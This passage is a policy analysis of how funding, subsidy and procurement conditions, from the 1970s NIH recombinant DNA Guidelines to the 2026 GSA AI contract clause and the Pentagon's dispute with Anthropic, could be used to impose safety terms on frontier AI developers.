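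The Cambridge City Council unanimously passed an ordinance in February 1977. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, it made the Guidelines binding in the city and effectively barred experiments that needed the strictest containment. The ordinance also required institutions to train all laboratory staff and submit a manual of their procedures to a new city committee (Cambridge City Council, 1977).

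Harvard and MIT already had to follow the NIH Guidelines because of their federal grants. The ordinance mattered more for companies, and in 1981 the council extended it mainly with private manufacturers in mind. The additions included yearly inspections of large facilities and health checks for employees. One company, Biogen, planned to open in East Cambridge and had said it would be happy to follow the Guidelines (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

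By 2000, more than 40 companies doing recombinant DNA work had located in Cambridge despite its strict local rules, according to *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000). Being near Harvard and MIT presumably mattered more to them than avoiding an inspection. In a town with less to offer, similar rules might have driven companies to the next town.

Cambridge's rules remain in force. The city's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) applies to corporations as well as universities, and the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Policies and Procedures* (2017) describes how laboratories apply for a permit. If NIH abolishes its Guidelines, the last version stays in effect in Cambridge. That provision could soon matter, since NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would replace the Guidelines.

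Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own DNA research laws. Berkeley, for example, required private research to follow the Guidelines. But most of the country never had such a law, and an escaped organism could spread beyond city limits. Fredrickson considered a patchwork of local rules one of the most serious threats of the period, and by 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment saw little activity under these laws.

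### Ice-minus bacteria and the 1986 framework

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice form, and so cause frost damage. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley removed the gene for the protein and proposed spraying the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants, where they might crowd out the ordinary kind. NIH approved the field test in 1983.

The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several allies. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of actions that could significantly affect the environment, and the plaintiffs argued that NIH's approval was such an action. A federal judge blocked the test in May 1984. The appeals court agreed in February 1985 that NIH had not properly considered whether it needed to prepare an environmental impact statement (Environmental Law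 Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985)).

A California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, was planning a similar test. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (United States District Court, District of Columbia, 1984) lists federal health officials and the university as defendants, but not the company. The university needed NIH's approval because it took NIH money, and that approval gave the plaintiffs a federal action to challenge. The company had asked for NIH's approval voluntarily. Under the Guidelines, it could have sprayed the same bacteria on the same kind of field without asking.

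EPA closed this gap with a pesticide law, which covered the bacteria because they were meant to displace a pest. It issued the company a permit, which a court upheld in March 1986 (Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986)). EPA suspended the permit that same month after learning that the company had already tried the bacteria on trees on its roof. It also initially fined the company $20,000, and NIH could not have imposed either penalty.

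Three months later the White House issued the *Coordinated Framework*, which divided oversight of biotechnology among the FDA, EPA and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws. Those laws apply to particular uses of a product, such as a food, a drug or a pesticide, regardless of who paid for the research. This gave the government strong authority over companies that wanted to sell something or release it outdoors, but much less over experiments that stayed in the laboratory, where a dangerous organism can infect someone long before there is a product to approve.

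### The Select Agent Program

Congress did pass a law covering everyone who handles a pathogen or toxin on the select agent list, whoever funds the work. Congress began regulating transfers of these agents in 1996 and extended the controls to possession in 2002. A laboratory must register before it can possess a listed agent, and the people with access must pass a background check.

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the microbe. The university treated her but broke the law by not reporting the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also failed to report blood tests showing that other workers had been exposed to Q fever. The Sunshine Project, the group that had surveyed biosafety committees in 2004, obtained the records and publicized them in 2007. That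 June, CDC ordered the university to stop all its select agent work. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

CDC could stop the dangerous work directly instead of threatening grants for other research, and it could fine the university without having funded it. Even so, the suspension stopped every select agent project on campus, including the well-run ones, and the penalties did not solve the problem of detection. CDC learned of the infections more than a year late, from an outside group that had filed a public records request. The group could use such a request because the university was a state institution, and a private company would not have had to answer one.

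The program also covers only what is on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls the program a partial exception to the lack of an overarching, enforceable US law on laboratory safety, and notes that other federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

### Horsepox

In a paper published in January 2018, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues described how they had built horsepox virus. They ordered pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier, joined them and used them to produce live virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work, which cost roughly $100,000, because it hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine.

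Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, and scientists think it is extinct in nature. Critics were worried about its close relative smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. They argued that anyone who wanted to make smallpox could now follow a published method. Evans thought the technology had already made this possible and that governments needed to acknowledge that.

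American funding conditions did not apply to the experiment because it took place in Canada with private money. They would not necessarily apply even if a company paid for the same work in the United States today.

| Where the work takes place | What would apply |
|---|---|
| A university with NIH grants for recombinant research | The NIH Guidelines, including review by the biosafety committee. The university must also evaluate the work under the July 2026 policy and report it if it is DGOF or potential DGOF |
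| The company's own laboratory, with no federal funding | Neither the Guidelines nor the 2026 policy |
| The same company laboratory, but in Cambridge | The Guidelines, as city law |

The Select Agent Program would not apply in any of these cases, because horsepox is not on its list. The company would need FDA approval to test a vaccine on people or sell one, but by then the virus would exist and the method might be published.

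Horsepox is a harder case than the recombinant DNA work of the 1970s. The drug companies of that period had a lot to lose from an accident because they had large laboratories, insurers and products to protect. People with much less at stake can afford an experiment that costs $100,000. The main danger from the horsepox work also came from the published information, which the containment rules companies had agreed to follow do not address.

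### Reaching suppliers through their customers

Evans's team did need to buy DNA, as would most people repeating the experiment. In 2024 the federal government adopted a rule that used this dependence. Starting that October, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened purchases, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*.

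A DNA supplier may never receive a federal grant, but some of its customers do. Suppose it sells $10 million worth of DNA a year, 40 percent of it to federally funded laboratories, and makes a profit of 10 percent. If it refused to screen orders, it would lose those laboratories as customers and $400,000 a year in profit, so it would accept any screening system that cost less than that. If it has to screen every order to qualify, the condition on public money will also lead it to check orders from customers who have no federal funding.

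The rule gives no such incentive to a supplier whose customers are all privately funded, and a buyer who wants to avoid screening can look for such a supplier. Screening might not have stopped the horsepox project either, because suppliers would normally approve a university virologist with a plausible purpose. The policy was also short-lived in its original form, because the May 2025 executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also directed the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework.

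### Bills to cover private research

The same order directed the science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. An executive order can't create a new crime or a licensing system on its own, so such a strategy still depends on Congress or on powers that agencies already have.

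Congress has not passed a general law covering privately funded research. The Risky Research Review Act, one of the 2025 bills for an independent review board, would apply only to proposals for federal funding. In July 2026 the drafters of the new gain-of-function policy were still calling for a statute. The Carter administration's 1977 bill, which would have required a register of every recombinant DNA project in the country, would have covered more private research than the Risky Research Review Act.

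## How frontier AI is financed and where public money enters

Most recombinant DNA research was federally funded when NIH wrote its rules in the 1970s, but frontier AI is financed privately, in amounts far beyond any research agency's budget. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company figures collected by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together, that is up to $740 billion. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies' spending of this kind has nearly tripled in two years.

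OpenAI and Anthropic have no wealthy parent company, so they depend on customers and investors. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had raised $15 billion by November 12, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026)).

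| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 plans | Up to $740 billion |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion |
| NIH's whole budget, 2024 | $48 billion |
| Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI | $5 billion |
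| Federal AI research outside defense, mid-2020s | Roughly $3 billion a year |

The four companies plan to spend the equivalent of NIH's yearly budget about every 24 days. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure also includes warehouses, and many data centers serve customers rather than train new models. But even if only a tenth of the spending went to frontier training, it would still be far more than federal research money.

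The revenue figures come from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Several agencies are contributing to the Genesis Mission (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*), and companies have made gifts to it. The mission's entire $5 billion is less than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

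Ownership of computing has moved the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of large AI computing clusters, measured by performance, rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share may be higher, because companies are less likely to publish details of their systems. The spending plans for 2026 make a return to public ownership unlikely.

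### What a federal exclusion would cost one developer

Frontier developers don't depend on public research money, but they do sell to the government, and the compliance model can count that income too. As before, p is the chance of a sanction, F is the yearly income at risk, T is the number of years of exclusion, and C is the cost of complying.

Suppose the government told Anthropic to delay one release a year by a month for safety testing, or lose its federal business. The inputs are:

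- **F = $500 million.** In March 2026 an Anthropic executive told a court that the company expected more than half a billion dollars in yearly recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026 (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Some of that may come from customers other than federal agencies.
- **T = 5 years**, as in the university example, and as in the ban that HHS imposed on EcoHealth Alliance.
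- **p = 1%**, also as in the university example.
- **C = $675 million.** Anthropic's sales in October were running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. Its older models would keep selling during a delay, so the example assumes that the company loses a tenth of one month's revenue.

The tenth is a reasonable guess. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's yearly sales rate rose by $10 billion in October, which is about $830 million more in sales each month. Losing one month of that growth would cost a similar amount.

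| Case | p | F | T | Expected loss | C | Worth complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month delay, all federal income at risk | 1% | $500 million | 5 years | $25 million | $675 million | No |
| Only Defense Department income at risk | 1% | $150 million | 5 years | $7.5 million | $675 million | No |
| Private customers leave too | 1% | $3 billion | 5 years | $150 million | $675 million | No |
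| The government is likely to act | 50% | $500 million | 5 years | $1.25 billion | $675 million | Yes |
| The condition is an outside test with no delay | 1% | $500 million | 5 years | $25 million | $10 million | Yes |

The $150 million is what Anthropic expected to lose each year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. The $3 billion stands in for the "multiple billions" that its finance chief thought a government blacklisting could cost the company in 2026. The $10 million for a test is hypothetical.

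In the first case, Anthropic would comply only if it thought the chance of exclusion was above 27%, compared with 0.15% for the university. If the delay cost a whole month's revenue, Anthropic would not comply even if exclusion were certain, because the delay would cost more than the $2.5 billion in federal income it would lose over five years.

A chance above 27% isn't absurd, though. A company can't hide a public product release the way a laboratory can hide a forbidden experiment. The government would also find it easier to punish an AI supplier than a university whose research it had chosen to support, because other companies sell similar models. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the day after the company publicly refused to drop two restrictions on military use.

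That case also suggests that a sanction can affect a company's dealings with its business customers. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with worries, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions could cause "material revenue losses" (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). If $3 billion a year were at risk, a 4.5% chance of exclusion would justify the delay.

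But the government may not be able to use that wider effect lawfully. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the Defense Department could choose its own suppliers. The court had already blocked the measures with an injunction in March, so although Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, this growth doesn't prove that the company could easily do without federal customers.

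Public-sector income of $500 million is about 0.6% of Anthropic's yearly sales rate. South Dakota risked a similarly small share of its budget in the drinking-age case, and by 1988 every state had adopted a minimum age of 21. A small share of income can be enough to secure compliance when complying costs little. A developer might therefore accept outside testing, incident reports or better security to keep federal business, but probably not a long delay to a profitable model.

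As with universities, the model leaves out reputation and the company's own views on safety. It also counts revenue rather than profit, so the comparison is fair only if federal and private sales are about equally profitable.

### Past research, training and tax breaks

These figures understate how much public money has contributed to AI. From the 1960s, the Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the early AI work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Science Foundation supports university AI research and graduate students, some of whom later work for frontier developers. Kim's argument that AI companies built their own foundations is more accurate for their data centers than for their ideas or staff.

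However, the government can't withhold a grant it paid in 1985, and the grants it could withhold today go to universities. If a doctoral student on a federal grant takes a job at OpenAI, the company doesn't take on the university's obligations. A funder could require every student it supports to take a course in AI safety, much as NIH requires universities to train laboratory staff. That might influence how future employees think, but it wouldn't give the funder any say over what their employer releases.

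Tax rules help the companies more directly. Under a law of July 2025, a business can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. If a profitable company bought $100 billion of servers, the deduction would cut its federal tax bill by $21 billion that year, at the 21% corporate rate. Most of the benefit comes from paying tax later, because the company has no deductions left for those servers in later years. The delay amounts to a large interest-free loan with no safety terms. Any business that buys qualifying equipment gets the deduction, so officials have no chance to negotiate terms.

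### Federal support for data centers

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support large data centers and the factories and power equipment they need. The support could include:

- loans
- loan guarantees, under which the government repays the lender if the borrower can't
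- grants
- tax incentives
- offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase what a project will produce

A data center project can qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if it protects national security. Officials can also designate other projects.

The order sets no safety terms and doesn't mention testing the models that companies train in these buildings, protecting them from theft or deciding when to release them. It requires agencies to identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security," but that phrase places no duties on borrowers. Agencies could still write safety terms into individual loans or grants if the law authorizing the funding allows it.

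The order also reduces one obligation that can come with federal money, environmental review. In the ice-minus case, NIH's approval of a field test gave opponents a federal action to challenge under environmental law. The order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government substantial control, which makes it easier to provide the aid without that review. On a $10 billion data center, the presumption would cover a federal loan of $4.9 billion.

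Safety terms on such a loan might also bind the wrong company. The borrower could be a property developer that builds the data center and leases it to a hyperscaler, which rents computing to a frontier AI company. A promise about model testing would have no effect unless each of these contracts included it. NIH avoids this problem because the university that receives its money also employs the researchers.

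### Chip subsidies with conditions

Congress has attached demanding conditions to industrial subsidies before. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for building and equipping semiconductor factories in the United States. A company that took a grant could not significantly expand advanced chip production in China or other countries of concern for ten years, and the government could recover the whole award if the company broke this rule. Companies could not spend the grants on dividends or buying back their own shares. Applicants for more than $150 million also had to plan for their workers' child care and agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

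The restriction on China was close to institution-wide, because it covered factories that the grant did not pay for. It also applied to rich companies with other funding. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, accepted up to $6.6 billion in grants toward an investment of more than $65 billion in Arizona. So a private company may accept conditions on its wider business in return for a grant that covers about a tenth of a project's cost.

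A similar offer to AI companies would be expensive. Covering a tenth of the four companies' 2026 capital spending would cost $74 billion, about one and a half times NIH's budget. The government could offer less, but the companies were already building data centers without a subsidy, so many would turn down a small one if its conditions were strict.

Tax incentives can also carry conditions. The CHIPS Act created a tax credit for chip factories, and a company that breaks the rules on expanding in China has to pay it back. Congress could use the same design for data centers by making a credit depend on safety testing. None of the CHIPS conditions concerned the safety of AI models, but they show that government can attach conditions to funding even when an industry has ample private money.

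The government later gave up some of those conditions in return for ownership. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. According to Intel's announcement, the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The agreement also removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion of grants Intel had already received.

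Two months before agreeing to take a 10% stake in Intel, the US government took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The government paid nothing for the share, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier developer could in principle include a veto over releasing a model, whereas a 10% stake on Intel's terms would leave that decision with the company.

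### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the federal government might "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centers. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Later that day, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. The next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

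OpenAI rejected one kind of public support while asking for others. Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. It had also asked the White House, in an October 2025 letter, to extend the chip tax credit to AI data centers and servers.

A federal loan guarantee could give the government a lot of leverage without any spending at first. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion and a guarantee lowers its interest rate by two percentage points. The developer would save $2 billion a year, about three times the cost of the one-month delay in the Anthropic example, so if it cared only about money, it would accept the delay to get the guarantee.

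Enforcing the condition afterwards would be harder. Lenders would want a guarantee the government couldn't cancel, because otherwise they would bear the loss when the developer broke a safety rule. The government would instead need to penalize the developer, for example with a higher yearly fee. Taking responsibility for up to $100 billion of debt would also be a high price for influence over one company's safety testing.

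### How a financing crisis could create dependence

Private money may become harder to find. Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its sales in October were running at $81 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing, raise more money or renegotiate its contracts. In its filing, the company warned that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

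OpenAI's growth has already paused. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its latest funding round (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). By early December it had not finished raising the planned $20 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026).

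The companies that might rescue a developer are under financial pressure too. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending. Of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), only Microsoft generated more cash in the third quarter than it spent on operations and investment. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it cloud computing, so if Anthropic collapsed, their stakes would lose value and their cloud sales would fall.

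Investors are still putting money into AI, however. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A developer would come to depend on the government only if it ran short of cash, investors, lenders and cloud providers were all unwilling to help, and officials decided that its failure would be worse than the cost of a rescue. Falling share prices alone would not be enough. In 2025, Sacks favored letting a developer in that position fail.

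If the government did step in, a developer that needed $50 billion within days would find it hard to refuse the money, and would accept conditions it would have rejected a year earlier. Officials could ask for outside testing of every new model or the right to delay a release. The rules could cover all the company's models, as the NIH Guidelines cover all relevant research at a university.

A government rescuing an AI company might not ask for safety conditions. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the Treasury limited executive pay, dividends and share buybacks at banks it rescued. Those terms mainly protected taxpayers and answered public anger. Broader rules to make banks safer came through a separate law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010. A Treasury team arranging an AI rescue over a weekend would know how to write terms on pay and repayment, but would probably have no model testing agreement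 ready.

Safety terms could also conflict with repayment. If the government had lent a developer $50 billion, holding back a profitable model would make repayment less likely. Erwin Chargaff saw a similar conflict of interest at NIH in the 1970s, but here the government would have a direct financial reason to favor a quick release. The threat to withdraw support would also be weak, because officials would have rescued the company to prevent its failure.

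If the immediate danger was to banks that had lent against data centers, the government could rescue the banks and impose no new obligations on frontier developers. If it lent to a developer instead, cheap measures such as outside tests and protection against model theft would be the most likely to remain in the final terms, because they would do little to reduce the revenue needed to repay the loan.

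## Conditions attached to government purchases of AI

A frontier developer that wants no grant, loan or rescue from the government may still want to sell to it under a procurement contract. If the Department of Agriculture buys a chatbot to answer farmers' questions, the contract will cover the price, the chatbot's reliability and the handling of farmers' data. It will not normally cover the larger model that the developer is training. An NIH grant for recombinant research has a wider reach, because its conditions apply to all such research at the institution.

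### Can a contract cover the whole company?

For purchase conditions to apply across a developer's whole organization, the government would have to choose suppliers partly by how they behave beyond the contract. For example, it could refuse to buy from any developer that releases a frontier model without an outside safety test, even if no agency uses that model.

Presidents have imposed conditions of this kind by executive order. From 1965 to 2025, most companies with federal contracts had to follow rules against job discrimination throughout their workforce, usually including offices that did no federal work. Presidents often base such orders on a 1949 law about economical and efficient purchasing, and courts disagree about how much power it gives them. When President Biden ordered contractors in 2021 to have many of their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, three federal appeals courts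 thought he had probably exceeded his powers, though another initially ruled for him. Opponents of a company-wide AI safety order could argue that it regulates the developer without improving anything the government buys. The government could reply that a developer that is careless with its other models is a poor choice of supplier.

Congress has more freedom. A 2018 defense law bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even if the equipment has nothing to do with their federal work. Congress could pass a similar law covering developers that release untested frontier models.

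An agency acting alone has the least freedom to set conditions, because federal purchasing rules require it to buy commercial products on customary commercial terms where practicable. The software company Palantir made a similar argument when it asked the General Services Administration (GSA) to withdraw a proposed AI clause. It also claimed that GSA lacked independent authority to make a governmentwide rule, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

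### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use to make purchases. Its AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a temporary departure from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot or another product built on a large language model and the model handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

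Much of the clause protects that data. According to the law firm Parker Poe's summary (2026), the June draft would give the government ownership of its inputs to a model and the resulting outputs, and bar contractors from training models on the data. The final version adds protection for records that would show how the government works. For example, a sudden run of questions about one country's ports might reveal a military plan.

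The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor also has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less accurate or less constrained by safety guardrails. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can stop using the model at any time.

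The terms on bias come from a July 2025 executive order telling agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles." GSA's June draft banned contractors from building in partisan or ideological judgments. After more than 75 comments, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content," and contractors must supply documentation related to the old principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently (Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026)).

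GSA made larger concessions on permitted uses. Its March draft licensed the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose," but the June draft dropped that license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March draft would also have barred contractors from refusing to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies, LexBlog reported. The final clause still overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, but a developer's other limits on use could presumably survive.

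The clause also covers fewer companies than GSA first proposed. The March draft covered AI that contractors used while performing a contract, even if they never delivered it to the government (Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft imposed duties on model developers that might not be parties to the main contract. Under the final version, a subcontractor has duties only if it handles government data.

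The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to a safety term for frontier AI. If a developer made its chatbot more willing to answer questions about biological weapons, it would have to tell the agencies that had bought the chatbot under the clause. Those agencies could stop using it, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else. Neither Will nor Wiley describes any duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

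### The budget office's memoranda

The clause carries out policies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cites one of them, an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. M-25-22 directs agencies to bar vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial AI without permission, to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier, and to favor American products. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, applies the order on unbiased AI and directs agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a model description and an acceptable use policy.

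The strongest testing requirement is in M-25-21, also from April 2025, which covers the government's own use of AI. Before an agency relies on a "high-impact" system, for example to help decide who receives benefits, it must test the system for that intended use. The test could show that the system wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but it need not examine whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. None of the three memoranda requires a developer to test a model before releasing it to the public.

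### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its purchasing power much more aggressively in 2026, but it was trying to remove a developer's limits on how its AI could be used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August order. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the department. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its models.

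That fall the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. The department insisted that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

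Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Hegseth started the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for its civilian planes. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. The Justice Department also told the court that the designation itself left military contractors free to use Claude in other work, according to another Wiley alert, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

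The department formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A Lawfare analysis found only one publicly reported use of these powers before the dispute.

The California court considered a military purchasing law that covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary." The court found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic planned sabotage. It also found undisputed evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here." The court ruled for the company on most of its claims.

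The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling 2–1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Developers cannot fully predict how any frontier model will behave, so a court that accepted this concern as sufficient grounds could let the Pentagon exclude almost any of these models.

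On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Going into December, therefore, the California ruling protected Anthropic from the wider measures, but the exclusion under the 2018 act stood.

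### How much the threat achieved

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, even though it had good reason to expect a severe penalty. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." A company that objects less strongly to a demand might give in to the same threat. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a safety condition, which would usually conflict with their profits rather than their stated principles.

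The Pentagon had more success with other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). A buyer with several suppliers can get the terms it wants even if some sellers refuse. Switching suppliers would help much less with safety terms, because if a developer refused to test its models, the untested models would still be on the market.

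The government also needed Anthropic's products. In April, while the designation was in dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the company's new Mythos model. If a developer has the best model for finding security flaws, a ban hurts the agencies that need it, much as ending a university's grants hurts research that NIH wants done.

The six properties of an effective funding condition apply to the GSA clause and the Pentagon's demand as follows.

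| Property | GSA clause | Pentagon's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Low for large developers | Low. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average |
| Reach | The product sold and the government data it handles | Military use of Claude. The attempt to restrict contractors' other dealings had no legal basis |
| Clarity | Clear on deadlines, vague on "ideological content" | Clear. Anthropic had to drop two limits by a set time |
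| Detection | The seller's reports and the government's own tests | Immediate, because Anthropic refused openly |
| Sanction | The government can stop using the model at any time | The government acted within a day, but the courts disagreed about its powers |
| No easy exit | Weak. Sellers can turn to private customers or to agency contracts outside GSA | Weak. Anthropic had many private customers |

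Both conditions are weakest on dependence and exit. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At its October 2026 sales rate, Anthropic would earn $100 million in less than half a day, although its sales were much smaller when it refused in February. Several developers also offered their chatbots to civilian agencies in 2025 for $1 or less per agency. An agency can't threaten to withhold much money under such a contract, but it can threaten not to buy from the developer later at full price.

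### Could government purchases set a market standard?

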